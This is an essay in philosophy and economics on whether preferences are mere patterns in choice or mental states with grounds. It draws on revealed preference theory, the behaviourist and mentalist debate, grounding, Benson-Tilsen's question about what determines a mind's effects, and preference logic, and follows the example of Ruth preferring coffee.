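# Whether preferences over world states are more than regularities in choice

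## What a preference ordering tells us and what it leaves unexplained

A preference is a comparison that an agent makes between two alternatives, as when Ruth would rather have coffee than tea. Economics, decision theory and moral philosophy all rely on preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats them as "subjective comparative evaluations". They are evaluations because they concern what is worth having or doing, and subjective because each belongs to some agent, so "Ruth prefers coffee" does not mean that coffee is better. They are comparative because they relate two alternatives, whereas words like "good" or "desired" apply to one thing at a time.

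Over the last century these fields built a formal language for describing what an agent prefers. It does not explain why the agent has those preferences, and it is not obvious that there is an explanation to give. Some economists hold that a preference is only a pattern in choices, while their opponents hold that it is a state of mind that explains those choices.

### World states, orderings and utility functions

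Whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. So agents don't seem to compare goods themselves, as economists commonly say they do. Most philosophers say that agents compare propositions about how things stand. The most thorough version of that idea uses world states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be, in every respect the agent could care about. One such description could begin, "Ruth drinks hot coffee at her desk at nine, three pounds poorer, and everything else goes on as usual."

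No real agent has a complete world state in its head. *Values*, a reference page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), points out that an agent's values have to refer to its own model of the world, which is far smaller than the world and probably loses information. World states are therefore an idealisation, but they are useful because comparing them leaves out nothing that matters to the agent.

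A preference ordering is a relation that says, for each pair of world states, which one the agent prefers or that she is indifferent. The usual starting point is the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. Ruth strictly prefers A to B if A ≽ B and not B ≽ A, and she is indifferent if both hold. Theorists standardly add two conditions:

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

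Suppose Ruth prefers the coffee state to the tea state and the tea state to the water state. Transitivity then requires her to prefer the coffee state to the water state, and completeness requires her to prefer one state or be indifferent between the two for every other pair.

People violate both completeness and transitivity. Someone may be unable to say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids or the extinction of the giant panda. A standard case against transitivity uses a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each later one with a single grain more than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste one grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. These are real difficulties for the formalism, but the question of what underlies a preference arises just as much for an agent whose ordering is complete,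 transitive and fully known.

A utility function assigns a number to each world state so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the agent prefers A to B. For Ruth, it could assign 3 to coffee, 2 to tea and 1 to water, or just as well 100, 7 and −4, since only the order of the numbers matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stresses that such a function carries no information beyond the ordering itself. Some orderings have no utility function that represents them. Gérard Debreu's 1954 example was a lexicographic ordering, which ranks options by one feature and uses another only to break ties.

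Choices under uncertainty need more than an ordering of outcomes. In a simple case from *Values*, going left keeps the world as it is, while going right leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. Ranking the good outcome above the current state and the current state above the bad outcome does not settle which way to go. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, addressed this by using preferences between gambles to construct utilities whose differences are meaningful. The theorist still starts with the preferences and chooses numbers to fit them.

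People easily forget that utility is derived from preferences, because "utility" used to mean something else. Many earlier economists took it to be pleasure, and thought people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should restrict themselves to rankings. Economists then came to treat preference as basic and to define utility in terms of it. So "Ruth prefers coffee because it has more utility for her" was once a psychological hypothesis that might have been false. On the modern reading it only repeats that she prefers coffee, although the word "because" makes it sound like an explanation.

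### From choices to an ordering and back

A choice function records what an agent picks, or would pick, from each set of options. For example, Ruth's might return coffee from {coffee, tea, water} and tea from {tea, water}. Formally, it takes any non-empty set of options and returns the one or more members that the agent has not ruled out.

We can derive a choice function from a complete and transitive ordering by assuming that the agent always picks the best available option. We can also derive a preference relation from the agent's choices. The simplest method counts X as at least as good as Y if the agent picks X from some set that also contains Y. If we know what the agent picks from every set of options, this relation is complete, but it isn't always transitive. Economists call it a revealed preference.

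The method works well for Ruth but less well for Erna, a polite dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry who likes apples but dislikes taking the last piece of fruit. When the choice is between the last apple in the basket and nothing, Erna takes nothing. When there is also an orange, she takes the apple. Because she has chosen each option when the other was available, the method counts each as at least as good as the other. This wrongly implies that she is indifferent between having an apple and going without.

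The obvious fix is to describe the options as fuller world states. "Erna has an apple and an orange remains" and "Erna has the last piece of fruit" are different states, so her choices no longer conflict. But someone had to know or guess that Erna cares about emptying the basket, because her choices alone don't determine which description to use. The definition of a world state has the same dependence, since it requires a state to be complete in every respect the agent *could care about*.

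### Three claims about Ruth

Here are three things one might say about Ruth, all of which could be true together:

- Ruth picks coffee over tea.
- A feature rule predicts her picks: prefer the state with the coffee taste.
- Something makes taste, and not some other feature, control her preference.

We call these three claims the choice claim, the rule claim and the control claim. A feature is any property that a world state has or lacks, and a feature rule is a function that takes the features of two states and returns the preferred state. Unlike the choice claim, the rule claim summarizes a long list of Ruth's choices in one line and covers states she has never encountered, such as those involving coffee from a café that opens next year.

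A preference ordering does not establish the control claim, partly because several rules can fit the same choices. If Ruth's coffee always arrives in a brown cup, a rule about cup colour predicts her choices as well as a rule about taste. More data could separate the two rules, for example from offering her tea in a brown cup. So suppose the data are unlimited and the taste rule survives every test, including all the hypothetical ones.

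Ruth's brother Tom faces the same two states and prefers the tea. The coffee state has the same taste in both cases, so the taste alone cannot be what makes Ruth prefer it. Something differs between Ruth and Tom. Her rule and his would correctly describe their different preferences however many cups we tested, but they don't explain what that difference consists in.

A rule can also predict a person's choices without identifying what caused them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes research, including work by Payne, Bettman and Johnson in 1993, according to which people often construct an overall preference when asked for it. On this view, their preferences about separate aspects of the options are often rationalisations supplied afterwards. This may well happen with food, since habit seems to shape what people like to eat. Ruth might sincerely say that she orders coffee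 for the taste, and the taste rule might predict her every order, even though the real cause was ten years of having coffee at nine. The research does not show that Ruth is rationalising, but it does show that she could be, even if the rule succeeds and her report is sincere.

An ordering can also be true of an agent even if nothing inside the agent corresponds to it. *Values* makes this point about systems in general, noting that one can use an ordering to define what a system optimises even if the system contains no representation of that ordering. Standard theory has mostly not gone beyond the ordering. Dietrich and List (2013) observe in *Where do preferences come from?* that rational choice theory analyses how an agent can act rationally given her preferences, but explains little about their origin and usually takes them as fixed from outside.

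### Grounds, causes, evidence and justifications

The control claim requires what philosophers call the ground of a preference, meaning the facts in virtue of which the agent has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) introduces "in virtue of" with the example of truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. Their being on strike consists, on this occasion, in their picketing. The picketing did not cause the strike; the company's handling of pay and benefits did. Picketing and striking are also different things, since drivers can strike by following every safety regulation so carefully that work is severely disrupted.

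The picketing is only part of what the strike consists in, or a partial ground of it, because the picketers must also work for the company. A full ground needs nothing added. In the case of Ruth and Tom, the taste of the coffee may well be a partial ground of Ruth's preference, but a full ground has to include something about Ruth.

Causes and grounds are easy to confuse because both answer the question "why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Explanation* contrasts a puddle that disappears because the air is warm with a cloak that has a colour because it is green. The warm air acts on the puddle over time, whereas the cloak's having a colour just consists, at that moment, in its being green. Suppose Ruth's grandmother gave her milky coffee every Sunday. Those Sundays may be among the causes of her preference for coffee. But someone who started drinking coffee at an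 office last year could have the very same preference now, so the preference does not seem to consist in those Sundays.

A grounding explanation can mention causes. A theorist might say, for example, that Ruth is in pain because some brain process plays the causal role of pain. This explanation refers to a causal role, but the link between the process and the pain is not itself causal. An account of preference could have the same structure. Alastair Wilson defends the minority view that grounding is itself a kind of causation. Even if he is right, it would not be causation of the ordinary kind.

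Evidence for a preference is anything that makes it reasonable to believe the agent has it, such as Ruth's order at the counter or her answer when a friend asks. Similarly, a glass bowl's shattering on the kitchen floor is excellent evidence that it was brittle, but the bowl was already brittle before it fell because of the bonds between its atoms. It is disputed whether a preference also exists before the choice and has some underlying basis. Behaviourists think that talk of preferences only redescribes choices, so they would deny that Ruth's choices are evidence for some further fact.

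A justification for a preference is also different from its ground. It bears on whether Ruth is right to prefer coffee, whereas bad preferences have grounds too. If a heavy smoker prefers a cigarette to a night's sleep, something grounds that preference even if nothing justifies it.

Most philosophers who work on grounding hold that no fact grounds itself and that two facts cannot ground each other. They also commonly hold that a ground cannot include irrelevant facts. For example, the existence of Beijing grounds the existence of the set whose only member is Beijing, but the existence of Beijing together with the fact that Gomer is a good dog does not. Some philosophers reject all these claims, and Chris Daly argues that the notion of grounding makes no sense. A reader who shares his doubts can take "the ground of Ruth's preference" as short for whatever would properly answer the question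 of what her having it consists in, which is all that the argument about Ruth and Tom requires.

### Benson-Tilsen's question

The same question has come up independently in the theory of agents, in a more practical form. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* describes the orthodox picture, in which an ideal agent consists of probabilistic beliefs, a utility function or preference ordering over world states, and a policy for choosing actions based on both. This picture takes the ordering as given. In *Fundamental question*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt (2023), asked what determines a mind's effects on the world, because he thought anyone hoping to build a powerful mind with effects they have specified would need to know.

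He defines a mind's effects as the difference between the world with that mind and the world without it. He asks about the direction of these effects rather than their size, and sets aside whatever the mind does only as a means to something else. This leaves a question close to that of basic preferences, the ones an agent does not hold because of any further preference.

One answer is that a mind's effects are determined by its physical parts and its environment, including every neuron or transistor, all the data, and all the tasks. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this names a sufficient cause but denies that it answers the question. It gives a would-be designer no guidance beyond changing something, somehow, about the parts or the surroundings. If someone asks why you moved your hand like that, they want to hear that you were trying to make a snapping noise, not a list of firing neurons. He concedes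 that a superintelligent listener could work out from the neurons that you were trying to make the noise, but the neurons would still not be the answer.

His other example is a request to point to the addition in a computer. The arithmetic unit is a natural place to point, but large enough numbers also involve the memory, and the code and perhaps the graphics processor play a part too. Pointing to the whole computer is safe but useless, and the usual view of grounding suggests why. If physical facts do ground a mind's preferences, a complete physical inventory will contain those facts, but it will also contain many irrelevant ones, so the inventory as a whole is not the ground.

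Benson-Tilsen then considers what he calls the trivial self-determination, the idea that the mind's effects determine the mind's effects. He takes it seriously because if you could run the mind, look at everything it did, adjust it and run it again until you liked the results, you would have all the control you wanted, and the question would need no other answer. But nobody can check everything a mind does. We can't even check everything a list-sorting program does, because there are too many lists.

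This verdict is right for a designer, but it is not quite enough for someone who wants to know what grounds a preference. If we had Ruth's entire choice function, with every pick she would ever make from every possible menu, we could predict all her choices and would have no practical need to look inside her. We would still have to explain the difference between her and Tom, unless the behaviourist is right that there is no further fact to explain.

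He then narrows the question to what he calls counterfactual determination, asking which element of a mind would change the effects if it were different. Almost every element would to some small degree, so he looks for compact ones that still settle most of the outcome. Such an element could be a tendency, a virtue the mind holds to, or a standing balance between several processes; he does not assume that it is a separate component containing a utility function.

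He also allows that there may be no such element, at least in some minds. In a comment on *We are confused about agency*, a post disputing that slogan, he called his question "more or less totally unaddressed". Another participant doubted that it has a clean general answer, and thought the same of the question of what determines how an embryo or an ecosystem develops. That may be right about minds in general, but there could still be a compact explanation of why Ruth in particular goes for the taste.

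### Three ways to go in a circle

"The effects determine the effects" is obviously circular. Accounts of preference can also be circular through more steps, which is harder to notice. If grounding runs in only one direction, no circular account can provide a ground for preferences.

It is circular to define Ruth's preference as her pattern of picking coffee and then explain her picking coffee by her preference. In her textbook, Joan Robinson mocked economists for making the same circle with utility. They define utility as whatever it is about goods that makes people want to buy them, then say that people buy goods to enjoy their utility. *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (Naked Capitalism, 2014) quotes the passage.

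It is circular to say that Ruth prefers the coffee state because of its relevant features, because we can identify those features only as the ones her preference depends on. The repair to Erna's case comes close to the same circularity if our only reason for counting the empty basket as relevant is that doing so makes her choices consistent.

The value circle is the oldest. In it, taste matters to Ruth because she values it, and she values it because it matters. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates similarly asks whether people are pious because the gods love them or the gods love them because they are pious. Either answer could be true, but giving both leaves the piety and the love unexplained.

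## Preferences as patterns in choice, and the case for a mental state behind them

If a preference is only a pattern in choices, Ruth and Tom differ only in that she picks coffee and he picks tea. There is then no fact about what makes taste control her preference. Economists worked out this view in the most detail, and their motive was practical, since they could see what people bought but had no good way to measure what people felt.

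### Samuelson's programme

By the 1930s most economists had followed Pareto in replacing pleasure with preference orderings. Paul Samuelson thought they had not gone far enough, because nobody can observe an ordering either. In 1938 he set out to remove "the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics. As Beck explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson accepted what the theory of preference implied about demand (how much people buy at given prices), but he wanted to derive those implications from restrictions on observable choices alone.

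His main restriction was the weak axiom of revealed preference. For an agent who picks one option from each menu, the axiom requires that if she picks X from a menu that also contains Y, she never picks Y from a menu that also contains X. In a shop, the menu is everything the customer can afford. So if Ruth buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she should buy the other basket only when she can't afford the first.

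Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss a case from Amartya Sen that shows how someone can violate the axiom. A man who takes the largest apple at home takes the second largest at a dinner party, out of politeness. Sen describes only the party choices in the top and bottom rows below, but the same habits fill in the rest:

| Apples on offer | At home he takes | At the party he takes |
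|---|---|---|
| large, medium, small | large | medium |
| large, medium | large | medium |
| large, small | large | small |
| medium, small | medium | small |

His choices at home satisfy the weak axiom, and exactly one ordering fits them: large, then medium, then small. At the party he takes the medium apple when the small one is available, then the small apple when the medium one is available. These choices violate the axiom, and no ordering fits them.

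The weak axiom can miss some inconsistencies when the observer sees only some of the menus. Suppose we offer Ruth only two drinks at a time, and she picks coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee. She never faces the same pair twice, so she has not violated the axiom, but her choices form a circle. If we then offered her all three drinks at once, any choice would violate the axiom. Picking coffee, for example, would conflict with her earlier choice of water over coffee. But shopping data never cover every menu, so in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger axiom that rules out such circles directly.

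Houthakker's stronger axiom closed a gap in Samuelson's results. Preference theory implies that once we compensate shoppers for their lost purchasing power, a small rise in the price of tea changes their demand for coffee exactly as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes their demand for tea. Samuelson could not derive this symmetry from the weak axiom, and in 1938 he said he couldn't see that it mattered. After Houthakker derived it from the stronger axiom, Samuelson said he had always wanted a theory with all the implications of the old one. In 1967 Sydney Afriat went further and showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

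So a programme for getting rid of utility produced good methods for calculating it. The mathematics doesn't favour either a behaviourist or a mentalist reading. A behaviourist can take the equivalence to show that "preference" was always shorthand for talking about choices, while a mentalist can take the same theorems to show how much we can learn about a person's mind from what she buys.

### The case for ignoring the mind

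The best-known modern defence of the behaviourist reading comes from Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. Dietrich and List find three claims in it:

- Only evidence about choices should count in testing an economic theory.
- The content of an economic theory consists only of what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications for choice are really the same theory.
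- An economic theory should represent choices, ideally by treating the agent as maximising some function.

The claim about content matters most in Ruth's case. Suppose one theory is that she orders coffee for its taste, and another is that she orders it from habit and only thinks the taste matters. If both predict the same order from every menu, on this view the difference between them is irrelevant to economics.

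This claim is about what "preference" means in economics, not about whether people have minds. Beck points out that an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean that she values red wine more. When she does economics, she uses the word in a different sense, much as physicists do with "work".

Economists also have good reasons to use "preference" to mean a pattern in choices. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks the main one is that they can leave the causes of choice unspecified. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful calculation, and psychologists disagree about how each of these works. Researchers have also successfully applied decision theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. With this definition, the same theory applies to anything that chooses consistently.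 An economist who wants to know how far a tax will reduce coffee sales may not need anything more.

### Is the theory empty?

Joan Robinson mocked talk of utility as circular, and revealed preference risks the same circularity. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962) she also objected that we can observe a shopper's response to two sets of prices only on two different occasions, and the shopper's preferences may have changed in between. We then can't tell how much of the difference in purchases is due to prices and how much to changed preferences. To separate the two, we would need independent evidence about the shopper's preferences, which the observations were supposed to provide.

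Sen's version, in "Rational Fools" (1977), concerns people's motives. If whatever someone chooses reveals her preference, and satisfying her preferences counts as maximising her utility, then a selfish person, a devoted altruist and a political militant all maximise their own utility, as long as each chooses consistently. So we can't tell whether people are selfish from the fact that they maximise their own utility.

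The standard reply is that consistency is a real restriction. The dinner guest violates the weak axiom, and Afriat's work gives an exact condition that a list of purchases must meet for a single utility function to fit it. The claim that Ruth's choices fit an ordering could therefore be false. This answers the charge that the theory is empty, but not Sen's objection, because he allowed for inconsistency and argued that consistent people can have any motives. The reply also does not show that a pattern can explain the choices that belong to it.

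The reply is also weaker than it looks, because fuller descriptions of the options make the dinner guest's choices consistent, just as they did Erna's. If we redescribed every option on every menu this way, no option would appear twice and nobody could be inconsistent. We can therefore test the axioms only together with some rule for describing options.

In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), Sen also asked why anyone expects the axioms to hold. He thought economists trust them mainly because they sound reasonable as claims about preference, not because anyone had tested them thoroughly. If nothing lies behind Ruth's choices, it is odd that her pick from one menu should constrain her pick from another. Behaviourists can reply with an evolutionary argument by Ken Binmore, which Thoma cites. Agents with inconsistent choices risk making trades that leave them worse off for certain,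 so they may have learned or evolved to be consistent without consciously weighing anything. That would explain why the pattern exists, but only by appealing to something other than the pattern, namely whatever the agents learned or evolved.

### A preference that lasts only as long as the act

One way to deal with Robinson's point about time is to stop assuming that preferences last. Economists of the Austrian school, who follow Ludwig von Mises, take this route. One of them, Murray Rothbard, spoke of "demonstrated" preference, because he thought that a choice shows a preference in the act and does not uncover a standing one. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, put this into formal logic. On their definition, an actor demonstrates a preference for end E over a different end F at time t exactly when

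- she performs an action directed at E at time t, and
- a different action, directed at F, is available to her at time t.

Their example is Robinson Crusoe, who can forage, fish from the shore or build equipment. In one version he builds a net in the first round, fishes in the second when he could have built a boat, and builds the boat in the third when he could have kept fishing. He demonstrates a preference for a catch of fish over more equipment in the second round and the reverse in the third, although the menu is the same. This would be inconsistent on Samuelson's approach, but it is not here, because no axiom connects rankings at different times. Mises wrote that "constancy and rationality are entirely different notions".

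This answers Robinson by making the ranking untestable. At any one moment, the only evidence is that Crusoe ranked the end he chose above each end he passed over. That evidence can't contain a cycle, so some complete ranking always fits it. Komendarczyk and colleagues accept this, and follow Mises in holding that economic laws come from the logic of action and that statistics can illustrate those laws but never refute them.

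Even this theory goes beyond observed behaviour in two ways. Its axioms require Crusoe to rank every pair of available ends, including pairs where he chose neither, and Komendarczyk and colleagues admit that no finite history of choices could confirm such a ranking. They therefore treat the ranking as a basic term of the theory that observers can't see, but deny that this commits them to a ranking in Crusoe's head before he acts. They also distinguish actions by the meaning they have for the actor, so walking for exercise and walking to work count as different actions. An observer who watches Crusoe hammer planks can't tell which preference he has demonstrated until she knows what he is trying to do.

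Ruth's order at nine o'clock therefore shows that coffee ranked above tea for her at that time, but it gives no grounds for expecting her to order coffee tomorrow. This supports the choice claim but not the rule claim, let alone the control claim. Saying that Ruth prefers coffee in general requires something that lasts from one order to the next, either a stable pattern in her choices or a stable state of Ruth.

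### Dietrich and List's case for mental states

Dietrich and List think a preference is a mental state. They first distinguish two views that are both called revealed preference. The first is that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the second is that economic theories describe only choices and patterns of choice. An economist can accept the first view and still believe that preferences are mental states, as the word "revealed" suggests.

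They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse a theory's evidence with its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans to develop theories about how ancient people lived, and paleobiologists use fossils and rocks to develop theories about the evolution of life. A science can also gain new kinds of evidence, as when physicists detected the Higgs boson after decades of treating it as purely theoretical. Economists could add what people say, or measurements of their bodies and brains, to what people choose. *How mindless is standard economics really?* makes the stronger claim that standard economics already uses such evidence, because some of its content can't be determined by any general procedure for observing choices.

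Psychology and linguistics went through the same dispute earlier. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield expected his field to discard words like "mind" and "ideas" and study only the sounds that speakers make. Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on B. F. Skinner did much to end that hope. Children learning a language hardly ever make certain mistakes that would be easy to make, and this is hard to explain without referring to how their minds process language.

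Dietrich and List then argue that we should provisionally treat preferences as mental states. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that something exists if our best theory could not be true without it, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theory. Our best theories of economic choice all contain relations that play the role of preferences, just as our best theories of physics contain electrons. So if economics is a normal science, we should accept that these relations correspond to something real. That something is likely to be a mental state, since it plays the role of a preference.

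The comparison with electrons is the argument's weak point. If Ruth's choices are perfectly consistent and we know what she would pick from every menu, her preference ordering and her choice function determine each other. A behaviourist can then agree that the ordering is real in the sense that the pattern in her choices is real. A physicist could not say that an electron is real only in the sense that its track in a cloud chamber is real. Dietrich and List concede that one could regard the question as mainly metaphysical in this ideal case.

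Their argument is stronger where the choices leave the explanation open, as with the dinner guest. He might rank combinations of apples and circumstances, he might want the biggest apple but follow a rule of politeness, or he might want his host to think well of him. All three explanations fit what he does at the table, but they involve different thoughts and lead us to expect different answers if we ask him. They may also predict different choices elsewhere. A guest who only wanted his host's good opinion would presumably take the large apple if he found the same apples in an empty kitchen.

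Gul and Pesendorfer could accept the kitchen test, since it is one more choice. They disagree with Dietrich and List over explanations that match in every possible choice and differ only in what goes on inside the person. Dietrich and List are right that such a difference could be real, since two calculators can give the same answer to every sum and have different circuits. But a difference in circuits is not a difference in arithmetic, and it would take a further argument to show that two people whose choices always match have different preferences because their thoughts differ.

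Economists can treat preferences as mental states without having to study brains instead. Some neuroeconomists hope to replace talk of preferences with descriptions of brain processes, and Gul and Pesendorfer object to this. Dietrich and List agree with the objection but deny that it supports a mindless economics, because a mental state is not a brain process. Even if every mental difference requires some physical difference, the physical description may not give the better explanation. Ruth and a stranger could both prefer coffee even if their brain processes were quite different.

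### What Romeo chose

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses Romeo to show that we can't infer a person's preferences from their choices unless we know what they believe. Juliet has taken a drug that makes her look dead. Romeo would most like to live with her, but he would rather die than live without her. When he finds her, he believes she is dead and drinks poison.

Life with Juliet was in fact available to Romeo, since she was about to wake up, but he chose death. By the rule for revealed preference, he therefore preferred death to life with her. That conclusion is false and leads to bad predictions. If a messenger had told him about the drug, he would have waited for her. The message would have changed his beliefs but not his ranking of the three outcomes.

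We can fix this by describing the options as Romeo saw them, which makes his choice one between death and life without Juliet. But then we need to know what he believed, and we can't learn that from his drinking the poison. He might drink it because he thinks Juliet is dead and can't live without her, or because he knows she is asleep and would rather die than live with her. We could ask him to bet on whether she will wake, but his bet is evidence of his belief only if we already know that he wants the prize. Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a large enough pattern of preferences among gambles, but his method requires the theorist to first describe the gambles as the agent understands them.

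A behaviourist can respond by treating beliefs as part of the circumstances. Then to prefer death to life without Juliet is to choose death when one believes that those are the options. Francesco Guala objects that this brings back the psychological concepts that behaviourists wanted to eliminate. That is a serious problem for Samuelson, who wanted to rely only on what he could observe, but less so for someone who merely wants to avoid taking a view on what motivates people.

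Thoma concedes that economists must describe options in line with the agent's beliefs, but maintains that a preference is still just a choice between options described that way. In related work that Beck discusses, she proposes including a feature in the description whenever the agent would choose differently depending on whether she believed it was present. Beck replies that these are precisely the features that the agent's motives respond to, so Thoma's proposal relies on motives after all. The two lists of features may well be identical, but a researcher could compile Thoma's without any theory of motivation, just by varying what people believe about their options and watching what they choose. Her proposal therefore still works as a method for finding which features change Ruth's choices, though it leaves open why they do.

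### Thoma's defence of the behavioural reading

Thoma's main argument is that mentalists misunderstand how people make decisions. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, because she has an important meeting and doesn't want to be nervous. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but wants to stay calm today. A decision theorist needs a more complicated model, because if the outcomes are just "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea", she prefers each to the other. To make her preferences consistent, the theorist must include in the outcomes the meeting, the caffeine, whether she is late, how much milk is left, and anything else that might change her choice.

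The preferences in the model are between very detailed outcomes, whereas the flatmate mentions attitudes to simple things like the taste of coffee. Thoma argues that only the simple attitudes explain the choice. Suppose a child swaps one card with a picture of a mythical creature for another and, when asked why, says she preferred it. We would think she was making fun of us, because we wanted to know what she liked about the card, such as its picture or its use in a game. It would not help if she listed every feature of both cards and said she preferred the whole of one to the whole of the other, because we still wouldn't know which features she chose the card for and which she put up with.

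Moreover, people often don't have the detailed preferences. Half asleep one morning, Thoma thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She never compares "coffee on a day with no meeting, when I'm not late and there is enough milk" with tea under the same conditions. Yet she acts intentionally and for a reason, and if her desires on balance favour coffee, she also acts rationally. Making coffee means leaving the house five minutes later, but nobody would say she intended to leave late. A mentalist who requires a detailed comparison must either credit her with a mental state she doesn't have or leave her choice out of the theory. The same is true of many reasonable choices people make without much reflection.

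A mentalist could answer that some weighing must go on unconsciously, since otherwise she would absent-mindedly make coffee before the meeting too. Thoma doesn't deny this, but thinks the weighing could lead straight to a choice, and that a further mental state between the two would explain nothing extra. At least one psychological model, decision field theory, works roughly this way. In it, a person attends to one aspect of an option at a time, adds up her evaluations, and chooses when the total reaches a threshold, so she may never evaluate the whole option.

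Beck thinks a mentalist can count the whole process as the preference, even though the person is unaware of most of it. The process responds to taste on most mornings and to the meeting when there is one. This seems a fair reply to Thoma's claim that the mental state is missing, but accepting it means accepting much of what Thoma says about reasoning, since a preference of this kind is no longer a judgement that the person reaches.

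Thoma holds that coarse attitudes, like the desire to taste coffee, are real mental states that help cause our choices. She rejects only the idea of a further mental state corresponding to each line of the decision theorist's model. She can therefore explain Ruth's orders by saying that Ruth likes the taste. Her argument is about what decision theorists should call preferences, and it doesn't support the idea that there is nothing behind the pattern of choices.

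### Choices and dispositions to choose

So far, "pattern in choices" could refer only to the choices someone actually makes, or also to those she would make if she had the chance. Thoma's definition allows both readings.

Actual choices alone don't determine what someone prefers. In an example from Guala that Beck uses, Tony and Vince both refuse to contribute to a neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to give money, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony would contribute if he thought his neighbours would, but Vince still wouldn't. Beck adds that Tony's regret, which is not a choice, is evidence of this difference even before any neighbour contributes.

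Beck also asks us to imagine observing Thoma only on days without a meeting. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we had seen, but it would be wrong about her. This is a good objection to the view that preferences are patterns in actual choices. The view that they are patterns in dispositions to choose avoids it, because Thoma was disposed all along to drink tea before a meeting.

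Treating preferences as dispositions therefore has several advantages. Ruth can prefer coffee while she is asleep, or in a town with no coffee. We can also be wrong about her preference after watching her for years, and our mistake would be about how she is disposed to choose. And her preference can differ from Tom's even if neither has ever had to choose between the two drinks.

A behaviourist who relies on dispositions has to appeal to what Ruth would have done, which nobody observes. Economists estimate it by fitting a utility function to the choices they have observed and using it to predict the rest. That works only if something about Ruth stays the same across the observed and unobserved cases. Samuelson distrusted preferences because they could not be observed, and a behaviourist who relies on dispositions can no longer object to preferences on that ground.

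Ruth's dispositions are also connected to one another. Suppose she picks coffee over tea, and also picks a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea. If a waiter grabbed her hand and forced it onto the tea, we would not expect her to switch to the coin toss for tea. Beck uses a case of this kind to argue that one choice does not produce the other, and that both come from whatever in the agent produces her choices. If we changed whatever produces them, we would expect both choices to change.

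Someone who knew only that the glass bowl would shatter if dropped would not know what made this true. Some philosophers, including Guala, identify preferences with dispositions of this sort and allow that the dispositions may have different underlying causes in different people. But even a complete list of what Ruth would pick in every situation says only what she would do if she were in each one. When she and Tom are both asleep, something about each of them at that moment makes the list true of her and not of him.

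## Preferences derived from features of world states

If we asked Ruth why she prefers coffee to tea, she would probably mention a feature of the coffee, such as its taste. Some philosophers, economists and logicians have built theories around such answers, deriving the preference ordering from features of world states. If a theory of this kind let us identify the features that matter to Ruth without relying on her preferences, it would explain much of why taste controls her preference.

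### Reasons for preferring a wine

Much of this work begins with a distinction that the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew in *The Logic of Preference* (1963). *Changing for the Better* (Liu 2008) quotes his example of someone who prefers claret, a red wine, to hock, a white one. If he prefers claret because his doctor has told him it is better for his stomach, his preference is extrinsic. It rests on a judgement that claret is better in some respect, which von Wright called a "ground or reason" for the preference. If he just likes claret more, his preference is intrinsic, and von Wright denied that his liking it is a reason for preferring it.

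Von Wright studied only intrinsic preferences. He deliberately left out the reasons for preferences and the ways they change. Later logicians took up both topics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes a woman who prefers claret because she likes the taste as having an intrinsic preference. The taste is as much a feature of the wine as its effect on the stomach, so her preference and that of the man who prefers claret on his doctor's advice both depend on features of the wine. But the man also prefers being healthy to being ill, and this preference, together with his belief about claret, explains why he prefers the wine. The woman has no such further preference, so hers is basic, and Ruth's seems to be too. A theory that explained only extrinsic preferences would therefore not explain Ruth's.

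The idea that preferences depend on features also appears outside logic. In 1966 the economist Kelvin Lancaster proposed that consumers' preferences over goods depend on the goods' characteristics, and in 1991 the philosopher Philip Pettit discussed how an agent's preferences depend on the properties of the alternatives.

### Alice's list of criteria

A simple way to get from features to preferences is to rank the features. The logicians de Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, took this idea from optimality theory, a theory in linguistics in which strictly ranked constraints pick out the best of several candidate expressions. Their example is Alice, who is buying a house and has three criteria:

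- C: the house is within her budget.
- Q: the house is of good quality.
- N: the house is in a nice neighbourhood.

Alice ranks the criteria C ≫ Q ≫ N, which means that each criterion outweighs all the later ones together. To compare two houses, she goes down the list to the first criterion that only one of them meets, and she prefers the house that meets it. If there is no such criterion, she is indifferent.

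If two houses are both within Alice's budget and both badly built, she prefers the one in a nice neighbourhood. She would also prefer a cheap, badly built house in a dreary street to a beautiful house she can't afford in a lovely street.

Then Alice wins a million dollars in a lottery, and quality becomes her most important criterion. She now prefers the beautiful house even if it is still over her budget. Neither house has changed, so, as with Ruth and Tom, part of the explanation must lie in the person, here in how Alice ranks the criteria.

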